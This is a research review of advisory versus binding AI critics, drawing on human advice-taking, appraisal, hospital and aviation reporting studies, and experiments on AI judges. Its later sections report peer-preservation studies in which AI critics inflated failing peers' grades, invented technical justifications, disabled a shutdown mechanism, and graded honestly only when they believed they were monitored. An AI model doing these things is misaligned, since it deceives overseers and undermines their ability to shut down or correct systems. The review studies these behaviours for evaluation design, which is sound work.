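The weight of advice measures only how much advice affects a person's answer to the current question. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested whether advice also improves a person's first estimate on the next question. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. Everyone answered the first ten questions without advice. On the next twenty, some received advice from the same person each time, some from a different person each time, and some received none.

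The average error of the students' first estimates rose from 65% to 70% without advice, and fell from 66% to 46% with a different adviser each time. By the end, the final answers of students with advice were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students without it. Only about 5 of those points came from moving towards the advice on the current question, and the rest were already present in their first estimates. In two further experiments, learning accounted for between 76% and 94% of the benefit when the advice was at least moderately good. Poor advice produced no significant improvement or harm.

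Schultze and colleagues think people recalibrate, for instance by noticing that their guesses are consistently higher than the adviser's. The students had a lot to correct, and those with the largest initial errors improved most, though chance alone would produce part of that pattern. An experienced engineer would probably learn less. But a critic that keeps pointing out missing ownership checks might lead an engineer to start writing them unprompted. Measuring how often engineers act on the critic's findings would not reveal this, because the critic has nothing to report when the checks are already there. The experiments do not show whether a block would teach as much as a comment, since participants were free to ignore every piece of advice.

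The third experiment also tested how well people recognise bad advice. Some students received estimates from the best of 76 earlier participants, whose average error was 22%, and others from the worst, whose average error was 146%. Students who knew nothing about the adviser's rank estimated the error at 37% for the best adviser and 49% for the worst. Even when they learned that their adviser had come last, they estimated only 58%. So they could tell good advice from bad, but greatly underestimated how bad the worst advice was. A developer who hears only that a critic is "less reliable" on some kinds of fault may also underestimate how often it is wrong, which is a reason to publish its false-alarm rate as a number.

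### How advisers behave when people can ignore them

In experiments, people who sell advice exaggerate much like advisers in the cheap-talk model. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisers compete for buyers in one experiment and paired each adviser with a single customer in another. Advisers were overconfident in both, and this helped them sell their advice. Competition made them more overconfident, including in a third experiment where advisers differed in quality.

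Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* relays a press account of Moore's work, in which buyers chose among advisers over several rounds. Confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers then gave increasingly precise answers. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

These experiments vary how hard advisers must compete, but none compares advice people can ignore with advice they must follow. They are therefore only indirect evidence that binding authority would make advice more candid. An adviser who no longer has to persuade the buyer might still overstate their confidence to win the next contract. The closest parallel for AI critics is a company that tries several and keeps the one whose advice developers follow most often. That company would reward whatever makes developers comply,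 including unwarranted certainty.

Advisers also react to what people do with their advice. In six experiments, Treffenstädt showed advisers that a decision-maker had either largely followed or largely disregarded their advice. Those whose advice had little influence thought the decision-maker was unfair, felt less motivated to continue and more often asked for a new partner. Yet they put in as much effort as before, and their advice stayed as accurate. The same pattern appeared when the decision-maker preferred a second adviser.

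Whether the adviser was more or less expert than the decision-maker generally made no difference, so even people whose advice deserved little weight resented seeing it ignored. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) also found that advisers penalise people who ignore their advice, but experts did so more than non-experts. Advisers in those experiments also penalised people for consulting several advisers.

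This suggests that advisory status harms human reviewers' willingness to keep reviewing sooner than it harms their reviews. The evidence comes from short sessions between strangers who could not explain their decisions, and a courteous reason for rejecting a comment might prevent much of the resentment. An AI critic does not react this way unless its design or training causes it to. People may also give its advice less weight than a human's. Treffenstädt cites an experiment in which people gave advice more weight when a real adviser was present, which suggests that they follow human advice partly out of politeness.

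Advisers do not want people to follow their advice completely. In 2020 experiments that they summarised for SPSP, Ache, Rader and Hütter asked advisers how far they wanted others to follow their advice on trivia-style questions. On easy questions, people followed the advice less than the advisers wanted. On hard ones, the advisers wanted people to move about a quarter of the way towards the advice, but people moved about half. Advisers were less willing to help someone again if they thought that person had relied on them too much. Ache and colleagues suggest that the advisers wanted the final answer to be accurate and knew that their own might not be, and that they did not want responsibility for somebody else's mistake.

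A veto makes people follow the adviser completely, even on hard questions where the adviser would have preferred less influence. A human reviewer with a veto might therefore raise fewer tentative doubts. Ache and colleagues did not test this, because their advisers could not control how much influence they had.

### Advice from machines and the right to adjust it

Experiments on machine advice seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. A study in the 2026 conference session *New Advances in Advice Taking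 Research* tested advice from algorithms and from algorithms combined with people, and found algorithm appreciation and no aversion.

The two early results are compatible because they concern different situations. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how people responded to an algorithm whose errors they had not seen, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people responded after seeing an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, and that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did. Developers reading a critic's findings are usually experts who have their own opinions and remember the critic's past mistakes. All three conditions make people more likely to discount advice, so results from lay people who are new to an algorithm probably overstate how readily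 developers will accept a critic's findings. People can also trust automated advice too much, which is called automation bias, and assessing that danger requires evidence from tasks closer to oversight.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts and had them choose in advance between their own judgment and an imperfect algorithm. Some participants could adjust the algorithm's forecasts if they chose it, while others had to accept them unchanged. Many more people chose the algorithm when they could adjust it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

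Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts can improve results even when every adjustment makes the forecast worse, because more people may then use the algorithm. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 10. If half of them choose the algorithm when they cannot change its forecasts, the average error is 15. If being allowed to move the forecasts by up to 2 points raises that share to 70%, and each of these people makes the forecast worse by the full 2 points, the average error falls to 14.4. The result depends on the algorithm being the better forecaster and on the adjustments being small.

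This gives some support to override rights, since developers may accept a critic more readily if they keep some control over its verdicts. But overriding a block is a much larger step than moving a forecast by two points, because it cancels the whole verdict. A closer equivalent would be a right to change part of the verdict, such as letting the shop's developers lower a finding's severity by one level. The experiments also suggest that even a limited right like this could be enough to make the critic acceptable. A team that let developers override everything would rely on their judgment far more than Dietvorst and colleagues relied on their participants'.

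### Who keeps the final say

In nearly all of these experiments, participants may disregard the advice, so the results show how much people use advice, not what happens when it is binding. Even "imposed advice" in this literature means only that participants see the advice without asking for it, and they can still ignore it. Participants gave imposed and optional advice similar weight, although fewer than 5% of the pooled results bear on this comparison.

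Two experiments are partial exceptions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the algorithm's forecasts were binding on participants who chose to use it without a right to adjust them. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's game, some managers delegated the decision to the worker. Both experiments show when people will give up the final say, but these people chose to do so. A developer whose company switches on a blocking critic may not have had that choice.

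## Workplace studies of candour in giving and receiving criticism

People at work often cannot choose who judges them, and they usually keep working with that person afterwards. The judgment may also affect their pay or their standing with colleagues. These consequences give both sides reasons to be less candid. A reviewer may soften criticism that would hurt someone, and a developer may hide drafts and doubts from a reviewer who can block the work. Studies of staff appraisals are mostly about the reviewer's candour, while studies of error reporting are mostly about the candour of people whose work is open to criticism.

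### Ratings that decide pay and promotion

A manager rating an employee may know whether the score will affect a pay rise or serve only for research or training. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the rating, with 57,775 people in total. Ratings for pay, promotion or retention were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development.

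That figure is corrected for measurement error, and the uncorrected gap is a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and that 10% of employees would fall below a pass mark in ratings collected for research. If all ratings rise by a quarter of a standard deviation when pay is at stake, only about 6% fall below the mark. Nearly four in ten of those who would have failed now pass.

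The corrected gap was 0.41 standard deviations in workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.50 among raters from real organisations and 0.22 among students, and 0.40 when people rated their subordinates and 0.09 when they rated their superiors. Jawahar and Williams suggest that managers inflate scores to avoid confrontation, to reward people they like or to encourage loyalty. Laboratory raters usually have no continuing relationship with the people they rate, and their ratings have no real consequences, so comparing workplaces with laboratories cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

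Some of these subgroups were small, such as the one for laboratory studies, which had only six. Three studies supplied 92% of the participants, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally to keep those three from dominating the average. The results also varied widely. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their spread implies that attaching consequences to ratings makes them harsher in about one setting in five.

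Consequences may also make ratings less consistent. Across more than 200 samples of employees rated by several supervisors, two supervisors' scores for the same person correlated at 0.61 when the ratings were for research and at 0.45 when they were for administrative decisions. This inconsistency is a more serious problem than uniform leniency, which a company could correct by subtracting the same amount from every score. The company would need to average two supervisors' administrative ratings to get about the reliability of one research rating. However, the research and administrative ratings came from different workplaces, and scores that bunch near the top of the scale can lower the correlation by themselves.

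Code reviewers judge a change rather than a person, and a blocked change usually harms its author less than a lost promotion would. Human reviewers may therefore be less lenient about code than managers are about staff. But if the online shop counted blocked changes in its engineers' annual appraisals, its code owner would be in much the same position as those managers.

### Why better-led hospital units reported more drug errors

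Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts a 1996 study in which the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found higher drug error rates in hospital units whose staff thought better of their nurse manager's coaching. She had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days, and their correlation with the coaching ratings was 0.74. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made the relationship slightly stronger.

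Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. If two units each make 20 errors, and staff report 90% of them in one unit and 30% in the other, the more open unit appears to make three times as many. Two results support her explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and 0.31 for errors that they also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

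With eight units, however, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.95. The difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the study does not show that open units were safer.

A later study of nursing teams measured both reporting and harm. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, teams whose nurse managers acted on what they said about safety reported more of their errors and made fewer treatment errors. This is consistent with the idea that reporting helps teams improve, although the managers' emphasis on safety may also have prevented errors directly.

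People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. In nine hospitals known for good nursing, researchers watched nurses deal with missing supplies or information and similar failures. The nurses worked around 93% of them without telling anyone who might have addressed the cause. Most of these failures were not the nurses' own errors, so fear of blame was probably not the main obstacle. They had little time, and asking for help was seen as a weakness in their profession. A promise not to punish developers may likewise achieve little if they lack the time to report doubts.

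### How researchers measure psychological safety

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) developed a survey of whether team members feel able to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error. In 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, 427 employees rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Agreeing that the team often holds mistakes against people lowered the psychological safety score. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers, which supports treating psychological safety as a property of the team.

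Teams with higher psychological safety scores reported more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. The correlation was 0.80, but the same people answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so their general feeling about the team could have influenced all their answers. Ratings from managers outside the team who received its work were more independent. Psychological safety correlated at 0.60 with their ratings of the team's learning and at 0.47 with their ratings of its performance. These two ratings correlated at 0.81, so they may largely reflect one overall impression.

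None of these correlations establishes causation. Psychological safety may encourage people to discuss errors, but people may also come to feel safe because earlier discussions went well. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe address part of this question in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, which reports a randomised trial at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with employees and varied the meetings' focus. Meetings that focused on employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety, so managers can influence it.

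Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from permissiveness. A team can reject bad work and still have psychological safety, as long as nobody humiliates or punishes the person who produced it. Her results are therefore not evidence against letting critics block work in itself. They suggest looking at what happens to a developer after a block, such as whether colleagues help fix the work or a manager adds the block to a tally.

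### Reporting without punishment in aviation

Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because they want pilots to disclose mistakes but can also penalise them. After TWA flight 514 crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to run a separate reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976, and reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

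According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Many people are willing to use it, but these figures don't show how much the protection from punishment contributes. ASRS has had the same principles from the start, so there is no earlier period without them for comparison. Growth in air traffic could also account for part of the increase. A rising count could mean more incidents, more candour or both, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

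Denmark offers a better test because its rules changed. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, as Christensen (2007) told an aviation conference. In 2001 parliament created a system that guaranteed reporters immunity and confidentiality. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that the law made breaching that confidentiality an offence. Over the next two years, flight reports rose by more than 75%, according to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

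The new law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity and confidentiality cannot explain the whole rise. Part of it may also have been a recovery from the earlier fall. That fall is more informative because it followed disclosure rather than a new penalty. Reporters evidently cared who could read their reports. Dekker and Laursen write that every reporting system that switched to confidentiality received many more reports.

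The Danish case suggests that a company could discourage candour by showing a critic's findings to more people. The design of ASRS suggests that it could help to separate the body that receives admissions from the one that can punish. At the shop, developers could tell an advisory critic about their doubts without their manager or the critic that decides on merges seeing the conversation.

### How engineers receive criticism from colleagues and from AI

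Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, interviewed 20 software engineers about code reviews written by people and by AI. Each engineer submitted some code, received written reviews from two or three other participants, and then saw ChatGPT-4o's review of the same code. About a year later, 15 of them returned to discuss a new AI review tailored to their preferences.

Some of the engineers found the human reviews "harsh" or "brutal". They mostly dealt with this by focusing on the fault rather than the tone, or by talking to the reviewer. Two said they avoided asking certain colleagues at work to review their code, and one of them chose less "picky" reviewers. If engineers can choose their reviewers, their code may therefore receive lenient reviews even when no reviewer softens any criticism. A compulsory AI critic would prevent engineers from choosing reviewers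 in this way.

Reviewers also softened the tone of their criticism. One engineer preferred to suggest an alternative rather than tell a colleague not to do something, because people who feel attacked defend themselves instead of listening. "I would check who owns the order here" gives the shop's developer the same information as "You forgot to check who owns the order", and the developer may be more likely to act on it. But if a reviewer doesn't mention the missing check, to spare the developer's feelings, the developer gets no warning.

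The engineers found AI reviews less emotionally demanding, partly because the AI was always polite. One said this made its criticism easier to accept, and another liked not having to worry about upsetting the reviewer. But the first AI reviews took more effort to read because they were long and sometimes missed the context of the code. Most engineers who returned preferred the tailored versions, which were generally shorter and clearer.

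Engineers also described a shared duty to the team when colleagues reviewed their code, but they felt that checking an AI reviewer's advice was up to them. One said he would have "no one to blame but myself" if something went wrong. That attitude could protect against automation bias, but it could also mean that fewer people feel responsible for the code, since no colleague shares the duty. Alami and colleagues conclude that AI should support human review and leave accountability with people.

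The interviews cannot show how engineers would react to a critic with a veto, because the AI reviews were advisory and no manager or colleague would judge the engineers by them. The human reviewers were strangers, and the study recorded what engineers said they would do rather than what they fixed. The engineers may also have liked the AI's praise as much as the absence of a human reviewer.

### What carries over to AI critics

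Most of the reasons Jawahar and Williams give for managers' leniency do not apply to an AI critic. It has no career or friendships to protect and does not have to work with a resentful colleague the next day. The operator can also leave what will happen after the verdict out of its instructions, whereas managers generally know when a rating affects pay. In these respects an AI critic resembles the laboratory raters, who were hardly more lenient when told a rating was for administrative use.

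But a critic trained on human writing may have learned to imitate human leniency without the motives behind it. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) warns that models which flatter users instead of correcting them can spread faulty code, and advises teams to test for this. Experiments that measure leniency in AI critics are better evidence than any comparison with managers. Leniency can also come from the people who configure the critic. An engineer who has working relationships to protect and is tired of colleagues' complaints about blocked changes can raise the severity threshold until the complaints stop.

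The developer's reasons for hiding things change less. She may not care what the critic thinks of her, but she may care a great deal about who reads its findings. Colleagues can see a finding on a pull request, and a company can easily count findings for each person. A developer who expects this might wait longer before sharing a draft, or keep her doubts to herself. The low emotional strain that Alami and colleagues observed may therefore not extend to a critic whose verdicts are public and can block a release.

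Letting developers run the critic privately on early drafts would remove much of this exposure. It would also let them resubmit until they learned what the critic lets through, which is the weakness found in models of veto bargaining. The shop could reduce that risk by giving the private and blocking critics different tests, or by having a person inspect some of the changes that pass. Where the developer is an AI agent, the problem becomes whether training rewards the agent for honestly reporting its own faults.

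Edmondson's comparison of voluntary reports with patients' charts also suggests how a team could check whether a new veto has made developers less candid. Each month, an engineer could examine a random sample of merged changes and record any faults and whether the developer had mentioned them beforehand. If developers admit to fewer problems but the audits find as many faults as before, the veto has probably made them less candid rather than more careful.

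## Experiments on AI critics whose verdicts have consequences

AI critics may become more lenient when a low score has consequences, as managers may when their ratings affect employees' pay. Researchers have tested this by telling critics what a low score would cause. Ali's experiment instead keeps the critic's reviews the same and changes only whether they can override a decision.

### Telling a critic what its verdict will cause

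In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI critics the same 1,520 responses to judge as safe or unsafe. The responses answered prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test how models handle harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, which tests general quality. They included sound answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline cases, such as an answer that correctly describes which household chemicals react to form toxic vapour but leaves out the safety advice.

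Each critic judged every response four times, with only its standing instructions changed, for 18,240 judgments in total. The baseline instructions described the critic only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three versions added a short note about what would happen to the models being judged: retraining if they consistently scored low, permanent shutdown if they consistently scored low, or release to millions of users if they consistently scored high. Gupta and colleagues expected critics to be more lenient when low scores could lead to retraining or shutdown, and stricter when high scores could lead to wide release.

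The table gives the share of HarmBench responses that each critic flagged as unsafe.

| Critic | Kind of response | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Borderline | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sound | 10.0% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Borderline | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Sound | 9.4% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
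| DeepSeek-V3 | Borderline | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sound | 14.0% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Every note made every critic flag fewer borderline responses. The average fall was about 6 percentage points, and the largest was from 33.1% to 23.3%, or about 15 of 150 responses. If critics' impressions of harm follow a bell curve, a fall of 6 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations. Managers' ratings rise by somewhat more, a quarter of a standard deviation, when pay is at stake.

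A critic can become more lenient without becoming less accurate. With the retraining note, Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer borderline responses but also fewer sound ones, so its remaining flags were slightly more reliable. It seems to have needed stronger grounds to object. This kind of change lets more harm through but doesn't make a veto harder to justify, because the cost condition depends on the ratio of false alarms to hits. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with the wide-release note, flagging fewer borderline responses and slightly more sound ones.

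The evidence for a general tendency is weaker than the HarmBench figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons on HarmBench and WildGuard (three critics, four kinds of response, three notes and two benchmarks). They report that critics flagged fewer responses, or the same number, in 58 of them, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their detailed tables show 56 (46 falls and 10 ties), against 16 rises. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each set of three notes shares one baseline. An unusually strict baseline run would therefore make the critic look lenient with all three notes.

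The results also differ between the two benchmarks. On HarmBench, flagging fell in 30 comparisons and rose in 3. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13, close to what chance would produce. On MT-Bench, which Gupta and colleagues left out of their count, the notes made critics stricter about refusals. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 55.0% of refusals without a note and 66.3% with the shutdown note.

A critic that reasoned about consequences should have become stricter after reading the wide-release note, since passing a harmful model would now expose millions of people to it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has left models inclined to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But each note also begins with a label in capital letters and describes an official evaluation, and no version of the instructions added a similar note without consequences. The experiment therefore shows that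 something in the notes changed the verdicts, but it may not have been the consequences.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the critics never mention the consequences in their reasoning. A program searched 4,560 texts in which DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned before answering, and found none of the listed words and phrases. Such a search would miss a remark like "a low mark would hurt this model". It also may not have worked as intended, because the list includes "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and some reasoning about drugs or weapons should contain these words even if the critic ignores the note. The result is poor evidence that reading a critic's reasoning cannot reveal leniency.

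Gupta and colleagues tested open-weight critics that newer models have long surpassed, and they did not test the leading proprietary models of the time. The notes also describe what happens to a model after many low scores. For the online shop, the equivalent would be telling its critic that the company replaces coding agents whose changes keep failing. If consequences made these critics lenient, a critic that learns it can block one change has much less reason to hesitate.

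### How far wording alone can move a verdict

To judge whether a 6-point shift is large, we need to know how much critics' verdicts change when the wording of their instructions changes but the stakes do not. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with critics that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

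Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by changing the sentence structure, swapping "must not" for "is prohibited from", or moving exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three people checked a sample of 500 rewrites, and all three had to agree that each was equivalent to the original. Because critics sometimes contradict themselves on identical prompts, the researchers also repeated the original prompt and subtracted that rate of disagreement. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but prohibited only "clear and significant" violations rather than any violation.

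| Critic | Verdicts that differ when the same prompt is repeated | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes after switching from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions affected Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the most, changing 6.4% and 9.1% of their verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated. In one case, an agent's record received the same verdict on every repeat, then the opposite verdict after the exceptions were moved, although none of them applied to the case. The affected cases also differed between critics, so a team that tests one critic's sensitivity to wording learns little about another's.

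In Weng and colleagues' data, switching the policy from strict to lenient changed at least four times as many verdicts as the average rewrite that preserved its meaning. Nearly all the verdicts that changed after the switch went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that critics react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The critics clearly respond to the policy's meaning, but they also respond to features of it that should not matter.

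GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the comparison, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was rewritten than when the same input was repeated. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changes came from equivalent rewrites of the policy in clear cases, but the similar rate on repeats means chance could explain those changes.

Another test is directly relevant to the control missing from Gupta and colleagues' study. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. Official-looking text can therefore change about as many verdicts as a note about shutdown does. But most of these changes made critics stricter, so extra text alone does not readily explain why Gupta and colleagues' critics became more lenient.

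Strictness of wording matters far more than either kind of added text. After the switch to a lenient policy, almost every verdict that changed went from unsafe to safe, so the share of agents that critics called unsafe fell by 32 to 71 percentage points. The typical fall would be smaller in ordinary use, because the human labels also depended on how strict the standard was in half of the cases that Weng and colleagues drew from their main benchmark, and only about a tenth of the full benchmark is like this.

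It is hard to tell from a team's own before-and-after figures how authority affects an AI critic. When a team lets its critic block merges, somebody will probably also change the instructions from "report anything that may be a problem" to "block only clear and serious faults". If the critic then reports half as many problems, the new wording could easily explain the whole drop.

Records of past decisions can influence a critic too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models written criteria for approving requests, along with similar past cases and their recorded outcomes. Four of the seven models shifted their decisions towards those outcomes. In one test the shift was 39.0 percentage points. Adding a sentence warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced it to 21.8. The study detected no such shift in Claude Opus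 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. Stronger models may be less susceptible, which is another reason for caution about applying results from older critics to current ones. Making a susceptible critic's verdicts binding adds a risk, because each mistaken block enters the record and makes the next one more likely.

### Grading an agent that will be shut down if it fails

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). A critic working for a fictional company had to assess another AI agent, its peer, whose work was bad enough to fail. According to the company's documents, an agent below the pass mark would be shut down, but nobody asked the critic to protect its peer.

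*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper from the same team, describes the design in detail. In one grading task, the critic read twelve months of revenue and costs and gave the peer a grade from A to C. The accounts showed a loss, which called for a C, and a C meant the peer would be shut down. In another task, the critic marked 20 of the peer's answers and reported the average mark. The pass mark for questions with factual answers was 80%.

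The critic also had a file describing 47 rounds of games it had supposedly played with the peer, in which players gain by trusting each other. The file gave their relationship a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Song's team chose games unrelated to the grading task so that a good history would give the critic no evidence about the quality of the peer's work.

To measure inflation, the team took the percentage of runs in which a critic lifted the failing peer above the pass mark, and subtracted the percentage when the documents mentioned no shutdown. If a critic passed the peer in 30% of runs with the shutdown rule and 10% without it, the inflation would be 20 points. The subtraction accounts for the fact that a critic can also pass bad work by mistake or because it is lenient with everyone.

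Kahn reports that critics raised failing peers' scores above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash had been told that nobody would monitor its notes, and in them it weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. According to the paper's abstract, protective behaviour was more pronounced towards cooperative peers, with rates of up to 99%. That figure is not an estimate of how often critics misgrade, because it covers several kinds of behaviour. Kahn connects a rate of 99.7% to switching off the shutdown mechanism, not to inflating grades.

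Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to the peer's shutdown, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal is easier for an operator to handle than an inflated score, because the operator can see that a verdict is missing. But if the shop's script merges any change that has no objection, a refusal has the same effect as an approval.

In one version of the experiment, the critic had authority to act on its own verdict and was told to run the shutdown command itself if the peer failed. Some critics were told that the company would review their decisions and would retrain or replace evaluators that broke the rules, while others were told that nobody was watching. Kahn reports that in some cases critics graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they did not. A team that tests a critic under obvious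 supervision could therefore overestimate its honesty. Because monitoring and the threat of retraining or replacement always came together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

An independent group repeated the research on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. For most tasks, the trend was in the same direction as in the original study. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Song's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. The model may have changed while its name stayed the same, and the same could happen to a critic that a company has tested and then given a veto.

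The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history with the critic the same. Across four models, critics protected the employee about as much as they had the AI agent. The critics had noticed the substitution, since a separate model that read their reports identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

This makes it unlikely that loyalty among AI systems drives the inflation. A general reluctance to cause harm through a grade fits better, as does imitation of how people write about colleagues in trouble. The two kinds of protection may still differ in size, because with 50 runs on each side and a rate near one half, a single comparison could miss a true difference of almost 20 percentage points. But the result does mean that assigning the critic to human work would not remove the problem. If the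 shop tells its critic that an engineer is on a final warning, the critic may go easier on that engineer's code.

Not every model behaves this way. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, had four models make shutdown decisions, some of them about a peer. Some models overrode the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied. The fictional set-up also limits how far either experiment applies to ordinary code review, where a failed check sends the work back for repair and no model is shut down.

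The critics knew the pass mark and the penalty only because both were in documents they read during the task. As a simple precaution, an operator can keep such documents away from the critic, ask it for findings or scores, and have a separate script compare them with the threshold. This is harder when the critic is an agent that explores a company's files by itself, because the merging rules are often stored alongside the code.

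### The same reviews under two rules

If a critic's feedback changes when it gains authority, comparing an advisory critic with a binding one mixes the effect of that change with the effect of the authority itself. Ali removes the first effect by collecting one set of reviews and working out what the outcomes would be under broad override, where any readable recommendation takes effect, and under the evidence gate, where only a proven repair of a broken rule does.

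In each task, a developer (here an AI agent) chooses one of seven options. It has to satisfy a fixed rule first and then pick the best option among those that do. Its proposal is therefore in one of three states:

- correct, meaning the best option that obeys the rule;
- a violation, meaning an option that breaks the rule;
- improvable, meaning an option that obeys the rule but is not the best.

For the shop, an address feature without the ownership check would be a violation, and a secure but slow version would be an improvable proposal.

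Let π be the share of proposals in a given state, and δ the change in the rate of best decisions when the gate replaces broad override in that state. The overall effect of the gate is then

Δ = π(correct) × δ(correct) + π(violation) × δ(violation) + π(improvable) × δ(improvable).

Part of the result follows from the rules. A gate that works properly leaves both correct and improvable proposals unchanged, so it cannot do worse than broad override on the correct ones or better on the improvable ones. The experiment measures how large these effects are. Ali used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on 96 policy tasks and 96 portfolio tasks. In the policy tasks, the critic had to protect one person's interests and then minimise the total distance between the chosen policy and what seven people wanted. In the portfolio tasks, it had to respect a budget and a minimum coverage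 for a protected group, and then maximise public benefit.

| Task and critic | δ, correct proposals | δ, violations | δ, improvable proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 points | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

In the policy tasks, each critic with broad override made 85 of 96 correct proposals wrong. The gate prevented all of these errors and blocked almost no improvements, because these critics rarely found the best policy. In the portfolio tasks, however, Mistral-Small-24B turned 84 more improvable proposals into the best option under broad override than under the gate.

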